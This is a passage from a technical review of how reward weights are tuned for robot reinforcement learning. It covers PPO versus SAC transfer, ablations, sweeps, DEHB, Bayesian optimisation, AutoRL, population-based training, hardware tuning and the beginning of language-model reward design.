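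Raffin corrected the robot's raised leg without changing the reward, where a designer might have added a penalty. Raffin set the command range from a trained PPO policy and ran an automated search over SAC's hyperparameters. On rough ground, SAC also needed steadier exploration and a change to how it estimated returns. Raffin suspected that the simulator's reward weights had been adjusted for PPO only after these changes still left SAC slightly behind.

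Sabatini and colleagues made similar repairs to SAC and kept the PPO rewards unchanged on seven different legged robots. SAC matched PPO on the four-legged robots and surpassed it on the humanoids. But they measured success by the same reward, and they note that a high reward on the G1 did not always mean natural movement. They also used γ = 0.97 for SAC and 0.99 for PPO, so the two algorithms maximized different objectives even with identical weights.

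The best evidence that weights can carry over from one learning algorithm to another comes from physical robots. *FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 with PPO and with FlashSAC, its own version of SAC, using identical reward terms and weights. With either algorithm, the robot walked on flat ground and climbed 15-centimetre stairs that differed from those in training. Training for flat ground took about 3 hours with PPO and 20 minutes with FlashSAC, and training for stairs took nearly 20 hours and about 4 hours. FlashSAC also rescales rewards automatically during training, which removes one common source of mismatch.

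*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reports that its short list of reward terms works with SAC, TD3 and PPO on two humanoids. The reward is meant to be nearly identical in each case, and the penalties increase as the robot learns to stay up longer. Both choices leave less of the reward to tune for one learning algorithm, though the experiments don't isolate the effect of either.

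These results suggest that rewards tuned for PPO are often good enough for another algorithm to learn the task. The style of movement carries over less reliably, because designers made the penalties that shape it just strong enough to suppress the faults they saw, and a new algorithm can produce different ones.

### When fitting the reward to the learner is harmless

One reply is that a reward is only a training tool. Singh and colleagues define the best reward for a given agent, so a designer who fits the weights to the learner is following their definition. If a team trains one policy, tests it on a separate task metric and never reuses the weights, it doesn't matter that those weights would have failed with another algorithm.

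The reply holds only if the metric covers everything the team cares about. The G1 with the flailing arms could pass a test of walking speed alone. Seo and colleagues conclude that even the usual score, the total reward per episode, may not show whether a policy is usable.

Fitting the weights to one algorithm can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. Booth and colleagues point out that if researchers tune the weights for a complete algorithm and then remove one component, performance may drop only because the weights suited the complete version. Measuring performance with a separate metric doesn't solve this, because the weights were still tuned for only one version. It would be fairer to tune the weights for each version, using the same number of training runs.

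Learners also change when teams upgrade their algorithms, train for longer, or copy weights from other projects, as 15 of the 24 people in the survey did. Sabatini and colleagues hope that robots trained in simulation will continue learning on hardware, where a different amount of data and exploration could make weights that worked before less effective.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. For a walking robot, the first definition might cover speed error, falls and peak torque, and it would stay fixed. The second would be the weighted sum, which the designer can retune whenever the algorithm changes.

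## How sensitive results are to single weights: landscapes, sweeps and joint search

Designers need to know how precisely they have to set a weight, and whether they can tune it separately from the other weights and the learning algorithm. An ablation removes a reward term and retrains the policy. A sweep changes one weight in steps while everything else stays fixed. A landscape varies two settings over a grid and plots the task metric at every point, like heights on a map.

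### Removing a term

An ablation shows what a term contributes while all the others are present. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a robot that rolls injured people over. The paper removes each reward term in turn and tests every new policy 100 times on each of five simulated bodies. Without the force penalty, the raw reward rose, but the robot used far more force. Without the smoothness penalty, the safety measurements stayed similar, but the robot completed fewer rolls and changed its force abruptly, which could hurt a patient. An ablation therefore needs several measures besides the reward.

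*SKATER* (2026) trains a humanoid to roller-skate by moving its feet apart and together without lifting them. When the symmetry term was removed from the full reward, the robot survived more often but shuffled, so a designer who looked only at survival would have dropped the term. When the penalty on wheels sliding sideways was removed, average slip rose from 0.191 to 2.541 and the robot began lifting its feet as if stepping.

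An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret. In *Acrobotics* (2025), removing a quadruped's penalty on torque variation had a negligible effect. The term's weight was a million times smaller than the weight on changes of command, which may explain the result. The penalty might have had an effect at a larger weight.

A term can also look useless because another term has the same effect. If two penalties each prevent shaking, removing either one changes little, but removing both brings the shaking back.

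Interactions can even reverse a term's effect. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go2 with and without an energy penalty, and with and without gait rules that constrain how long the feet stay in the air and how many touch the ground at once. The table gives the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled.

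| | No gait rules | Gait rules |
|---|---|---|
| No energy penalty | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Energy penalty | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The gait rules cut energy use by 20% when the reward had no energy penalty but raised it by 54% when the penalty was included. A designer who tested them only without the penalty would conclude that they save energy.

Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. *Fingers as Legs* compared seven rewards for its walking hand, using the same twelve random seeds for each. Removing the term for moving in the commanded direction raised a measure of five-finger participation by 0.31, with an uncertainty interval from 0.07 to 0.52. Even with twelve seeds, the effect could be slight or substantial. The comparison also kept the other weights fixed, so a reward retuned without the term might have done even better.

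### Changing one weight at a time

A sweep can show whether results stay about the same over a wide range around the current weight or worsen sharply close to it. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), a coding agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated quadruped on rough ground. Once it had a working reward, the agent mostly changed one kind of weight at a time and compared the speed errors.

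| Term | Weights tried | Best | Away from the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal gait | 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 | Larger speed error on both sides |
| Body height and tilt | −5 to −12 | −10 | Training broke down at −12 |
| Forward and turning speed | 5 and 2.5 to 8 and 4 | 7 and 3.5 | Higher reward but larger speed error at 8 and 4 |
| Variation in air time | 0 to −8 | −6 | Unstable training at stronger penalties |

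Raising the speed weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 increased the total reward from 153.4 to 174.1, while the speed error grew from 0.263 to 0.282. Multiplying 153.4 by 8/7 gives 175.3, so the larger weights alone can account for the higher reward.

The small differences in speed error are less certain. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best setting gave an error of 0.263 five times. Identical results to three decimals suggest that the runs shared a random seed, in which case they are little help in estimating how much the error varies by chance. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, two single runs must differ by about 0.028 to be statistically distinguishable. With twelve runs per setting, a difference of 0.008 between the averages is enough. The simulator also froze during some runs, so a bad weight was not always the cause of a failed run.

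The results of sweeping one weight apply only at the values where the other weights were fixed. Earlier in the same project, a robot trained with penalties of −10 on height and tilt and −0.1 on contact force failed immediately. The best run also used −10 for height and tilt, but only −0.01 for contact force. Other settings had changed too, so the contact penalty may not fully explain the difference, but the −10 penalties on height and tilt were not too strong in themselves.

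*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measures how sensitive a learning algorithm is to each of its settings. The measure is the absolute rank correlation between the setting and the score, divided by the sum of these values for all settings. For the VQ-BeT algorithm, the top three of 12 settings had a median combined share of 74.5%, where equal shares would give 25%. Applied to reward weights, this measure could miss the diagonal-gait term. If performance improves up to a weight of 0.5 and worsens beyond it, the correlation can be close to zero even though the weight matters.

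*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much an algorithm gains from tuning for each task separately, compared with using the best single setting for all tasks. By this measure, a weight can have a sharp performance peak and still count as insensitive if the peak is at the same value for every task.

### A map of weights and algorithm settings

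In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) mapped reward weights against PPO's hyperparameters in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a probe must land quickly. They varied the weights on distance from the landing pad, speed and tilt. The hyperparameters were the discount factor, the learning rate and λ, which sets how much PPO relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions.

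Dierkes and colleagues tested 100 values of each of two parameters and averaged ten seeds for each combination. One map therefore covers 10,000 combinations and requires 100,000 training runs, so maps this detailed are practical only for tasks that train very quickly.

The three weights behaved differently:

- **Distance:** the best weight depended strongly on the hyperparameters. The region of successful settings was also non-convex, which means that a setting halfway between two good ones can fail.
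- **Speed:** the best weight depended on the hyperparameters more weakly.
- **Tilt:** the best weight hardly depended on the hyperparameters and was mostly near zero, although the default is 100. The term seems to be largely irrelevant to learning this task.

Some maps had sharp boundaries, where a small change in a weight turned successful training into failure. Some ranges of weights did badly at every value of the hyperparameter. The best discount factor and λ changed with the distance weight, while the best learning rate barely changed.

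Even so, each map varies only two parameters and keeps all the others at their defaults. When Dierkes and colleagues later searched all the parameters together, the best combinations they found often lay outside the best regions of the maps. They attribute this to the changes in the other parameters.

### How DEHB searches many settings at once

For that search they used DEHB, which Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021), in *DEHB*, built by combining two older methods. The first, Hyperband, saves time by stopping poor candidates early:

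1. Draw 27 random combinations of settings and train each for one unit of time.
2. Train the best nine for three units, the best three of those for nine units, and the best one for 27 units.
3. Repeat with fewer candidates and longer first runs, in case some good combinations learn slowly at first.

The first two steps take 108 units, as much as four full trainings. Training all 27 candidates in full would take 729.

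The second method, differential evolution, combines three existing candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, by computing *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*), where *F* is often 0.5. For example, if their distance weights are 4, 6 and 2, the new weight is 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 6. The method then mixes the new values with those of an existing candidate and keeps either the mix or that candidate, whichever scores better.

In its first round, DEHB promotes the best candidates from short runs to longer ones. In later rounds, it uses the best short-run candidates as parents for new candidates, which it tests in longer runs. If short runs are misleading, the search can still make progress among the longer ones.

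Dierkes and colleagues used training runs of one ninth, one third and all of the usual number of steps, and ranked candidates by their average task metric over three seeds. Short runs could still favour weights that speed up learning over weights that produce a better final policy. Penalty curricula make this worse. Kordos and colleagues, for example, raise their energy weight over 12,000 iterations, so a run that stops early tests a much weaker penalty than the final one.

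### Searching the weights, the hyperparameters or both

Dierkes and colleagues compared joint search with searching only the weights or only the hyperparameters. Besides LunarLander, they used Ant and Humanoid, two simulated walkers that have to travel as far as possible, and Wipe, in which a robot arm cleans a table. The reward has three adjustable weights for each walker and seven for Wipe.

They ran every search five times and retrained each winner with ten new seeds. The table gives median scores on the task metric. Higher scores are better except in LunarLander, where the score is landing time.

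| What the search chose | Humanoid, SAC | Wipe, SAC | Humanoid, PPO | Ant, PPO | LunarLander, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (defaults) | 3273 | 101 | 4196 | 6785 | 273 |
| Weights only | 5284 | 108 | 4464 | 6706 | 287 |
| Hyperparameters only | 4881 | 132 | 4826 | 8111 | 265 |
| Hyperparameters, with random weights | 5913 | 134 | 5112 | 8013 | 262 |
| Both | 6033 | 136 | 5433 | 8049 | 234 |

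On Humanoid with SAC, tuning the reward weights helped more than tuning the hyperparameters. On Wipe, where the maximum score is 142, nearly all the gain came from the hyperparameters. A designer can't know in advance which will need more tuning on a new task, which is a good reason to search both.

The gains from the separate searches do not add up to the gain from joint search. On Humanoid with SAC, the separate searches gained 2,011 and 1,608 points, or 3,619 in total, but joint search gained 2,760, so the two kinds of tuning partly fixed the same problem. With PPO on the same robot, the separate searches gained 268 and 630, or 898 in total, but joint search gained 1,237. In that case, the better weights seem to have needed different hyperparameters to be fully useful.

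Joint search had an advantage except on Ant with PPO, where tuning only the hyperparameters scored 8111 and tuning the reward weights too scored 8049. The difference is less than 1% but statistically significant. Ant's default weights already worked well, so searching them mainly gave DEHB more settings to explore with the same budget.

Searching only the weights did slightly worse than the defaults on Ant and LunarLander with PPO. One likely reason is that a search picks the best of many noisy scores, so the selected combination often scored well by chance on its three seeds and does worse when retrained.

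### Random weights and the cost of a search

In one version of the experiment, DEHB chose the hyperparameters while the program drew the weights at random for each candidate. On Humanoid with SAC, this scored 5913, statistically indistinguishable from the 6033 of full joint search. On Wipe it was slightly but significantly worse, at 134 against 136. The result suggests that trying many sets of weights matters more than choosing each new set cleverly. It doesn't show that any random weights will do, because the search still kept the best combination it had tried.

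The ranges also helped. Dierkes and colleagues let each weight vary from zero to the next suitable power of ten above its default, so Humanoid's distance weight, with a default of 1.25, ranged from 0 to 10. The random draws therefore relied on someone else's knowledge of roughly how large each weight should be.

One search uses as much compute as 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. The Humanoid search with SAC took about 60 hours on an average of six GPUs. For a humanoid policy that takes 10 hours to train, 80 runs would occupy one GPU for 33 days, four times as long as 20 hand-tuned runs. Joint search needed no larger budget than the separate searches. With SAC, it matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget.

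Dierkes and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by their mean score minus its standard deviation, to favour consistent policies. For joint search on Humanoid with SAC, the variation between attempts fell from 12% to 1% of the score, and the score rose slightly to 6103.

The Wipe results show why a search should rank policies by the task metric. Policies from joint search wiped away more dirt than those from hyperparameter search but scored lower on the default reward, 127 against 134. The default reward gives the arm credit for staying in contact with the table, so a policy that leaves some dirt and keeps touching the table can score higher than one that finishes quickly.

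### When a weight changes the gait

Kim, Kim and Park (2024), in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, scored the gaits of two simulated quadrupeds over a grid of speed and torque weights instead of using distance travelled, which is a poor measure of how a robot walks. Their score combines torque, speed tracking, tilt and movement, so the balance among these four terms also affects which reward weights score best.

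The sweep for the 25-kilogram ANYmal covered a grid of four speed weights and seven torque weights. The score peaked near the middle of the grid, in similar places on rough ground and on stairs. On a four-by-four grid for a 260-kilogram robot, the score dropped abruptly instead of peaking. At the lowest speed weight, 2, this robot stood still whatever the torque weight.

Kim, Kim and Park explain that the heavy robot needs a lot of torque to walk, so a reward that stresses low torque makes it stop. But the robot stood still even at their lowest torque weight for it, 10⁻²⁰, which makes the torque penalty practically zero. Another term, perhaps the fixed penalty on joint motion, must have contributed. If the exponents are evenly spaced, neighbouring torque weights on the heavy robot's grid differ by a factor of a million, so the grid can't show the effect of small changes. The paper also doesn't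 report repeated seeds or the type of gait.

Two sweeps of energy weights do show which gaits resulted. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a Unitree Go1 for using little energy per metre and tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for that reward. At 0, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing almost together. At 0.5, it still used much more energy than at 1.0.

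With the weight at 1.0, a single policy moved the robot's feet one after another below about 0.4 m/s, then in diagonal pairs, and began to trot at about 1.1 m/s. Above 1.7 m/s, all four feet left the ground between steps. With the weight at 1.5, the robot still walked at lower speeds but stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s. Liang and colleagues consider the results fairly insensitive to this weight, which seems right for slow walking but not for fast running.

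Kordos and colleagues trained a Go2 robot with a reward that subtracts 0.008 for each watt of mechanical power. Without this penalty, the robot bounded, moving its front and rear legs in pairs, and took high steps even on flat ground. With it, the robot trotted and lifted its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground, but reached a somewhat lower terrain level, 3.11 instead of 3.72. Energy use and terrain level both fell gradually as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.008, and the robot learned to walk at every weight tested.

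A rough calculation suggests why the results could change gradually even though the gait switches. A 15-kilogram robot moving at 1 m/s needs about 174 watts at the bounding policy's cost of transport and 41 at the trotting policy's. At a weight of 0.008, bounding loses 1.39 per step and trotting 0.33, out of a maximum tracking reward of 1.5. Bounding tracks speed slightly better, but this adds only about 0.03 to its reward. By these figures, trotting gets more reward than bounding once the weight exceeds about 0.0002. Most of the tested range would then be above the switching point, where a higher weight only makes the trot more efficient. Kordos and colleagues report the gaits only at 0 and 0.008, so the switching point is unknown.

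A different weight on the same robot had a much narrower useful range. Kordos and colleagues tried replacing their constraints, including limits on torque and joint speed, with penalties, and scaled all the penalties by 0.1, 10 or 50. Only a factor of 10 led to a stable trot.

The preferred gait also depends on which quantity the reward measures. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a policy choosing among gaits under different rewards often chose bounding to minimize quantities that exclude pitching. Bounding also kept contact forces low, but it was not the best gait for tracking speed. When a reward combines several such terms, a small change to one weight can switch the gait if two gaits earn nearly the same total. If one gait earns much more than the others, the same change may only alter how high the robot steps or how much energy it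 uses.

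## Bayesian and population-based search: navigation robots and robot hands

DEHB, the search method in the previous section, builds new candidates by recombining old ones. Bayesian optimization instead fits a statistical model that predicts the task metric for untried reward weights, and uses the predictions to choose each new trial. Population-based training trains many policies at once and changes their reward weights during training.

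### Choosing the next trial from a model

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every weight vector (a complete list of weights). It assumes that similar vectors lead to similar scores. Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2018), in *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots*, give a widely used measure of similarity, which apart from a constant factor is

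exp(−½ Σ (dᵢ/ℓᵢ)²)

Here dᵢ is the difference between two vectors in weight *i*, and ℓᵢ is a length scale, roughly how far that weight has to move before the score changes much. Two vectors that differ in only one weight have a similarity of 0.61 if they are one length scale apart and 0.01 if they are three apart.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Train policies with a few random weight vectors and measure the task metric of each.
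2. Fit the model to all the scores so far.
3. For each candidate, calculate the expected improvement. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero.
4. Train a policy with the candidate that has the highest expected improvement, and measure its task metric.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the best policy so far succeeds in 80% of attempts. The model predicts 82% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 75% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 12. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 2.7 for B. The search tries B first because it could score well above 80%, even though its predicted score is lower.

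*PRISM* (2026) uses this loop to set the cost weights of a motion planner for two-armed robots. The planner needs no training, so testing a set of weights takes only one simulated attempt.

### Many weights and noisy scores

Similarity between random weight vectors falls quickly as the number of weights grows. If every weight is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and every length scale is 0.5, two random vectors have a typical similarity of about 0.26 with 4 weights and about 0.001 with 20. With 20 weights, a trial barely changes the predictions for most other vectors, so the search is not much better than random. Longer length scales for unimportant weights would help, but the program has to estimate which weights those are from the same few trials.

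In *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning*, He, von Rohr and colleagues (2024) search near a setting that already works. They argue that this is likely to beat searching the whole range when trials are limited. A designer with a 20-term reward could do the same by starting from a set of weights that already works. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li and colleagues use a language model to design whole reward functions, and rule out statistical models because fitting one would first require many full training runs.

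Random variation between seeds also makes the scores harder to model, especially if the variation is larger for some weights than for others. Near the edge of a workable range of weights, some seeds may learn to walk while others stand still, and a smooth model will predict an intermediate score that no run produces.

### AutoRL: navigation in office buildings

Google's AutoRL study shows how much computing an automated search can use. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to steer from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances to obstacles. In one task the robot drove to a goal, and in the other it followed a path marked by waypoints. The reward for reaching a goal had six terms:

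- a constant for each time step
- distance to the goal
- collisions
- turning speed
- distance to the nearest obstacle
- reaching the goal

The path-following reward had four terms: a constant for each step, distance to the next waypoint, collisions and coming too close to an obstacle. The search ranked policies by whether the robot reached the goal or, for path following, by the share of waypoints it reached. Chiang and colleagues call this measure the true objective.

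The search ran in two phases because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. The first phase kept the neural networks fixed and looked for the reward that led to the best true objective. The second kept that reward and looked for the best layer sizes, ranking policies by total reward, which was comparable because every policy trained with the same reward weights. However, the first phase can reject reward weights that would have worked well with a different network.

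This version of AutoRL used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, although people often associate AutoRL with Bayesian optimization. CMA-ES draws weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the vectors that scored best, without fitting a model of the score.

Chiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time, with DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 was developed. Each trial trained one agent and took about 12 hours, so running them one after another would take about 500 days. They report that training all 1,000 agents took 12 days.

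| Task and measure | Without AutoRL | With AutoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Path following: true objective in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Path following: success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Reaching a goal: true objective in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Reaching a goal: success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |

The headline gains of 23% and 26% are relative to navigation methods that don't use learning. Compared with the hand-tuned policies, AutoRL's success rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for path following and 2.5 points higher for reaching a goal. If Chiang and colleagues made 100 attempts in each of the three test buildings, chance could explain the 2.5-point difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward weights, because AutoRL tuned the networks too.

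The AutoRL robot drove smoothly forwards, while the hand-tuned robot kept switching between forward and reverse. This switching made its paths longer, and it could not see obstacles behind it because its lidar covered only 220 degrees.

The winning weights are hard to interpret. The path-following reward penalises a step in collision as much as being 37.5 metres from the next waypoint, while the other reward penalises it only as much as being 0.36 metres from the goal. The second penalty may be smaller because that reward also adds 0.671 per metre of distance from the nearest obstacle, so the robot already loses reward as it approaches a wall. A wide range of collision weights might also work equally well, since the search only had to find one good combination.

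For path following, the search also chose distances such as the spacing between waypoints and how close the robot had to come to count as reaching one. The robot learned to follow paths well only after Chiang and colleagues included these distances in the search. They suggest that the search found distances the robot could achieve despite its noisy sensors.

They then ran the policies on a Fetch robot without further tuning. It followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision and got through a corridor 30 centimetres wider than itself in all four attempts. It also avoided a person playing with a dog. The only failures they saw involved obstacles below the lidar's view, such as feet. The policies transferred to a physical robot, but the tests included no hand-tuned policy for comparison, so they don't show whether the search improved the transfer.

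### AutoRL on simulated bodies

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied AutoRL to four simulated bodies, this time using a Gaussian process to choose the trials. Their selection rule favours the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, its predicted score plus a multiple of its uncertainty. With a multiple of 2, the estimates for candidates A and B in the earlier example are 84 and 99.

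Each reward had only three or four weights, for progress, effort, impacts and staying alive, and a search trained up to 1,000 agents. That is many agents for so few weights, so the results provide little evidence about rewards with 20 terms.

With SAC, searching the weights beat searching the hyperparameters on all four bodies, and the distance travelled on Humanoid was 489% higher. With PPO, the weight search did better on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or on a task in which the humanoid stands up. Dierkes and colleagues also found that weights mattered more than hyperparameters on Humanoid with SAC, but by only 8%. The 489% is therefore a poor guide to what another project could expect.

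The searches produced different weights for SAC and PPO. The next table shows the weights for Humanoid, each divided by the weight on forward speed to cancel the overall scale.

| Term | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1 | 1 |
| Effort | 1.09 | 2.53 |
| Impacts | 0.37 | 4.35 |
| Staying alive | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The ratio of the impact weight to the speed weight is almost 12 times larger for PPO. This fits the earlier evidence that rewards suit particular algorithms, but it is weak evidence by itself because repeating the search with the same algorithm might also produce different weights.

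In the standing-up task, the choice of metric changed which behavior ranked best. Faust and colleagues ranked policies by the height reached, because hardly any stood fully upright. The best policy rose steadily to just above kneeling. When they ranked policies by the benchmark's usual total reward, the best one repeatedly jumped up and fell over.

### Changing weights during training

The searches described so far train a new policy from scratch for each weight vector. Population-based training instead trains many policies at once and periodically replaces the networks and settings of weak ones with copies from strong ones. It then randomly changes the copied settings, a step called mutation, and continues training.

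Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, used this method on a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand. Its tasks were to grasp and hold an object, throw it into a container, or move it to a series of positions and orientations. After an initial 200 million simulation steps, the program compares the policies every 20 million steps:

- The best 30% continue unchanged.
- The middle 40% keep their networks, but their settings mutate.
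- The worst 30% each copy the network and settings of a random policy from the best group, and the copied settings mutate.

Each numerical setting has a 20% chance of changing. If it does, the program multiplies or divides it by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. A changed policy then gets 50 million steps to adapt before the program compares it again. Without this delay, the program could discard a useful change before the policy had adjusted to it. It may still discard a change that helps only much later.

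Each policy starts with a tolerance of 7.5 centimetres, which tightens to 1 centimetre as the policy improves. The program ranks the policies by a score that depends mostly on the tolerance until it reaches 1 centimetre, and on the number of successes after that. For example, a policy with ten successes in a row scores 0.6 at 4.25 centimetres and 11 at 1 centimetre. The program can't use total reward, because a policy could move up simply by having larger weights, or the number of successes alone, because success is easier at a looser tolerance.

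A population of eight policies did better than eight independent PPO runs in every task, using about the same amount of computing. When a single arm had to match both position and orientation, none of the independent runs reached the 1-centimetre tolerance. With two arms, the population's best policy achieved nearly 40 consecutive successes out of a possible 50. Training took 30 to 40 hours on eight GPUs.

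### Which weights changed on the robot hands

DexPBT mutates reward weights as well as PPO's settings. The table gives the starting and final values for the best policy in one two-arm experiment.

| Reward for | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand towards the object | 50 | 74.8 | +50% |
| Raising the object | 20 | 22.1 | +11% |
| Lifting it clear of the table | 300 | 414.4 | +38% |
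| Moving it towards the target | 200 | 263.5 | +32% |
| Reaching the target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | +32% |

All five weights rose, so the ratios between them changed much less. Relative to the weight on reaching the target, the other four changed by −16% to +13%. A single mutation could have produced any one of the five changes, so the final values may partly reflect chance.

The reward may have needed so little retuning because its main terms take effect one after another and so rarely compete. The hand earns reward for getting closer to the object than before, then for lifting it, then for bringing it closer to the target. It earns nothing more for keeping the object near the target without reaching it.

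The experiments also don't show how much the reward mutations contributed, because the comparison with independent PPO runs changes the reward weights, the PPO settings and the copying of good networks all at once. Testing a population with fixed reward weights would separate the effect of the mutations from the effects of the other two changes.

Petrenko and colleagues don't list the weight on the joint-speed penalty among the settings that mutate. If it stayed fixed while the task weights rose by about a third, the penalty became roughly a quarter weaker relative to the task. The ranking score doesn't measure smoothness, so the search didn't directly select for gentle motion. The trained policies pushed the robot to its limits, which Petrenko and colleagues warn could damage a real one.

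Because the weights change during training, a population-based search produces a schedule of weights, and the final column of the table gives only the last values. A new policy trained with those values from the start might not perform as well. To repeat the schedule, another team would need the history of the winning policy, including which networks it copied and when. Petrenko and colleagues plot such histories for three PPO settings but not for the reward weights. Unlike a penalty curriculum, this schedule comes from random changes and selection, so the weights need not rise steadily.

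*Isaac Lab* (2025), a robot simulation framework, now includes a version of DexPBT. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, used population-based training to teach 16 policies at once to pick up and turn objects, and ranked them by success rate. They mutated PPO settings such as the learning rate and discount factor, but not the reward weights.

Lee and colleagues later trained camera-based versions of their policies, which two physical robots with multi-fingered hands used to insert pegs. A separate controller kept the joints within their limits and prevented collisions, so safety depended less on getting the penalty weights right.

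### Tuning against measurements from a physical robot

All these searches scored policies in simulation. Designers revise rewards by hand after watching a physical robot, as Xie and colleagues did with Cassie, but few if any published automated searches rank reward weights by hardware measurements. Earlier hardware searches tuned other quantities, usually a few controller settings that a robot could test immediately.

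Rai and colleagues tuned a hand-designed walking controller on ATRIAS, a 64-kilogram biped attached to a boom. The settings included how strongly the controller corrected the torso's angle and where the robot placed its feet. Each trial lasted a minute or less. Of 100 random combinations of five settings, 10 made the robot walk. Ordinary Bayesian optimization found a walking gait within 10 trials in three of five searches, and within 20 trials in four.

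They then changed the measure of similarity, counting two combinations as similar if they made a simulated robot walk similarly. All five searches now found a walking gait within three trials. With nine settings, none of 100 random combinations produced walking at the original sequence of speeds, so the researchers chose an easier sequence.

In *Combining Simulations and Real-robot Experiments for Bayesian Optimization of Bipedal Gait Stabilization*, Rodriguez, Brandenburger and Behnke (2018) tuned two ankle-correction settings on a small humanoid, using 106 trials in simulation and 20 on the robot. Their penalty, which mainly measures unwanted tilting, fell from 13.77 with expert-chosen settings to 9.3. A simple random search with up to 25 robot trials reached 11.04, about 60% of that improvement.

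*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion* (2019) used 25 robot trials, which took less than 15 minutes, to tune an input to an already trained policy. Reward weights take much longer to test because each new set requires training a new policy. Training time is therefore a bigger obstacle than wear on the robot. If each training run took 10 hours and each walking test took a minute, 40 candidates would need 400 hours of training but only 40 minutes of walking.

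The result is also difficult to measure. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that rewards and speed-tracking scores depend on quantities such as body velocity and foot contact, which were not available on its physical Unitree Go2. The study instead commanded constant speeds and measured the robot's performance by hand.

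Hardware data can also help correct the simulator. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) used CMA-ES to match simulated motor friction and torque limits to those of Boston Dynamics' real Spot robot. After retraining with only minor changes to the reward weights, the robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s.

The closest recent case adjusts reward weights while a physical robot learns. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 with a reward for forward speed and penalties for roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt). A fixed formula sets all three weights from how close the robot comes to a tilt limit of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees:

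- roll weight = (roll/0.2)²
- pitch weight = (pitch/0.2)²
- speed weight = 1 − roll weight − pitch weight

The formula uses roll and pitch estimates from recent attempts, with an allowance for random variation. At a roll of 0.1 radians and a pitch of 0.05 radians, the weights are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.69. If the two penalty weights would add up to more than 1, the formula scales them down to a total of 1 and sets the speed weight to zero, so the robot learns only to reduce its tilt.

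With this rule, the simulated robot reached 0.6 m/s after 500 attempts, compared with about 0.3 m/s for the best fixed penalty that also kept the robot within its limits. The physical robot learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each. It never fell and reached about 0.3 m/s after 40 minutes. The physical trials had no comparison with fixed weights.

The method lets the user set limits instead of weights, which is easier when a limit has a physical meaning, such as a safe tilt angle. But the formula doesn't compare sets of weights by how well the finished policies perform, so it is not a search. The experiment had only two penalties, both for tilting, so it doesn't show whether the formula could balance a reward with 20 terms on hardware.

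## Language models that revise rewards and weights

The searches in the previous section adjust only the weights of reward terms that someone has already written. A language model can also write the terms, because a reward function is a short piece of code. This automates the designer's part of the manual loop, from proposing a reward to deciding what to change after training.

A typical round has five steps:

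1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines what a reward can measure, such as joint speeds. It writes several reward functions, including their weights.
2. A program discards code that doesn't run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. The program scores each policy with the task metric and records the value of every reward term at intervals during training.
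5. The language model receives the best reward, its score and these per-term curves, and writes a new batch of variations.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) developed this loop with GPT-4 in *Eureka*. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 rewards. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, even though the PPO settings suited the experts' rewards.

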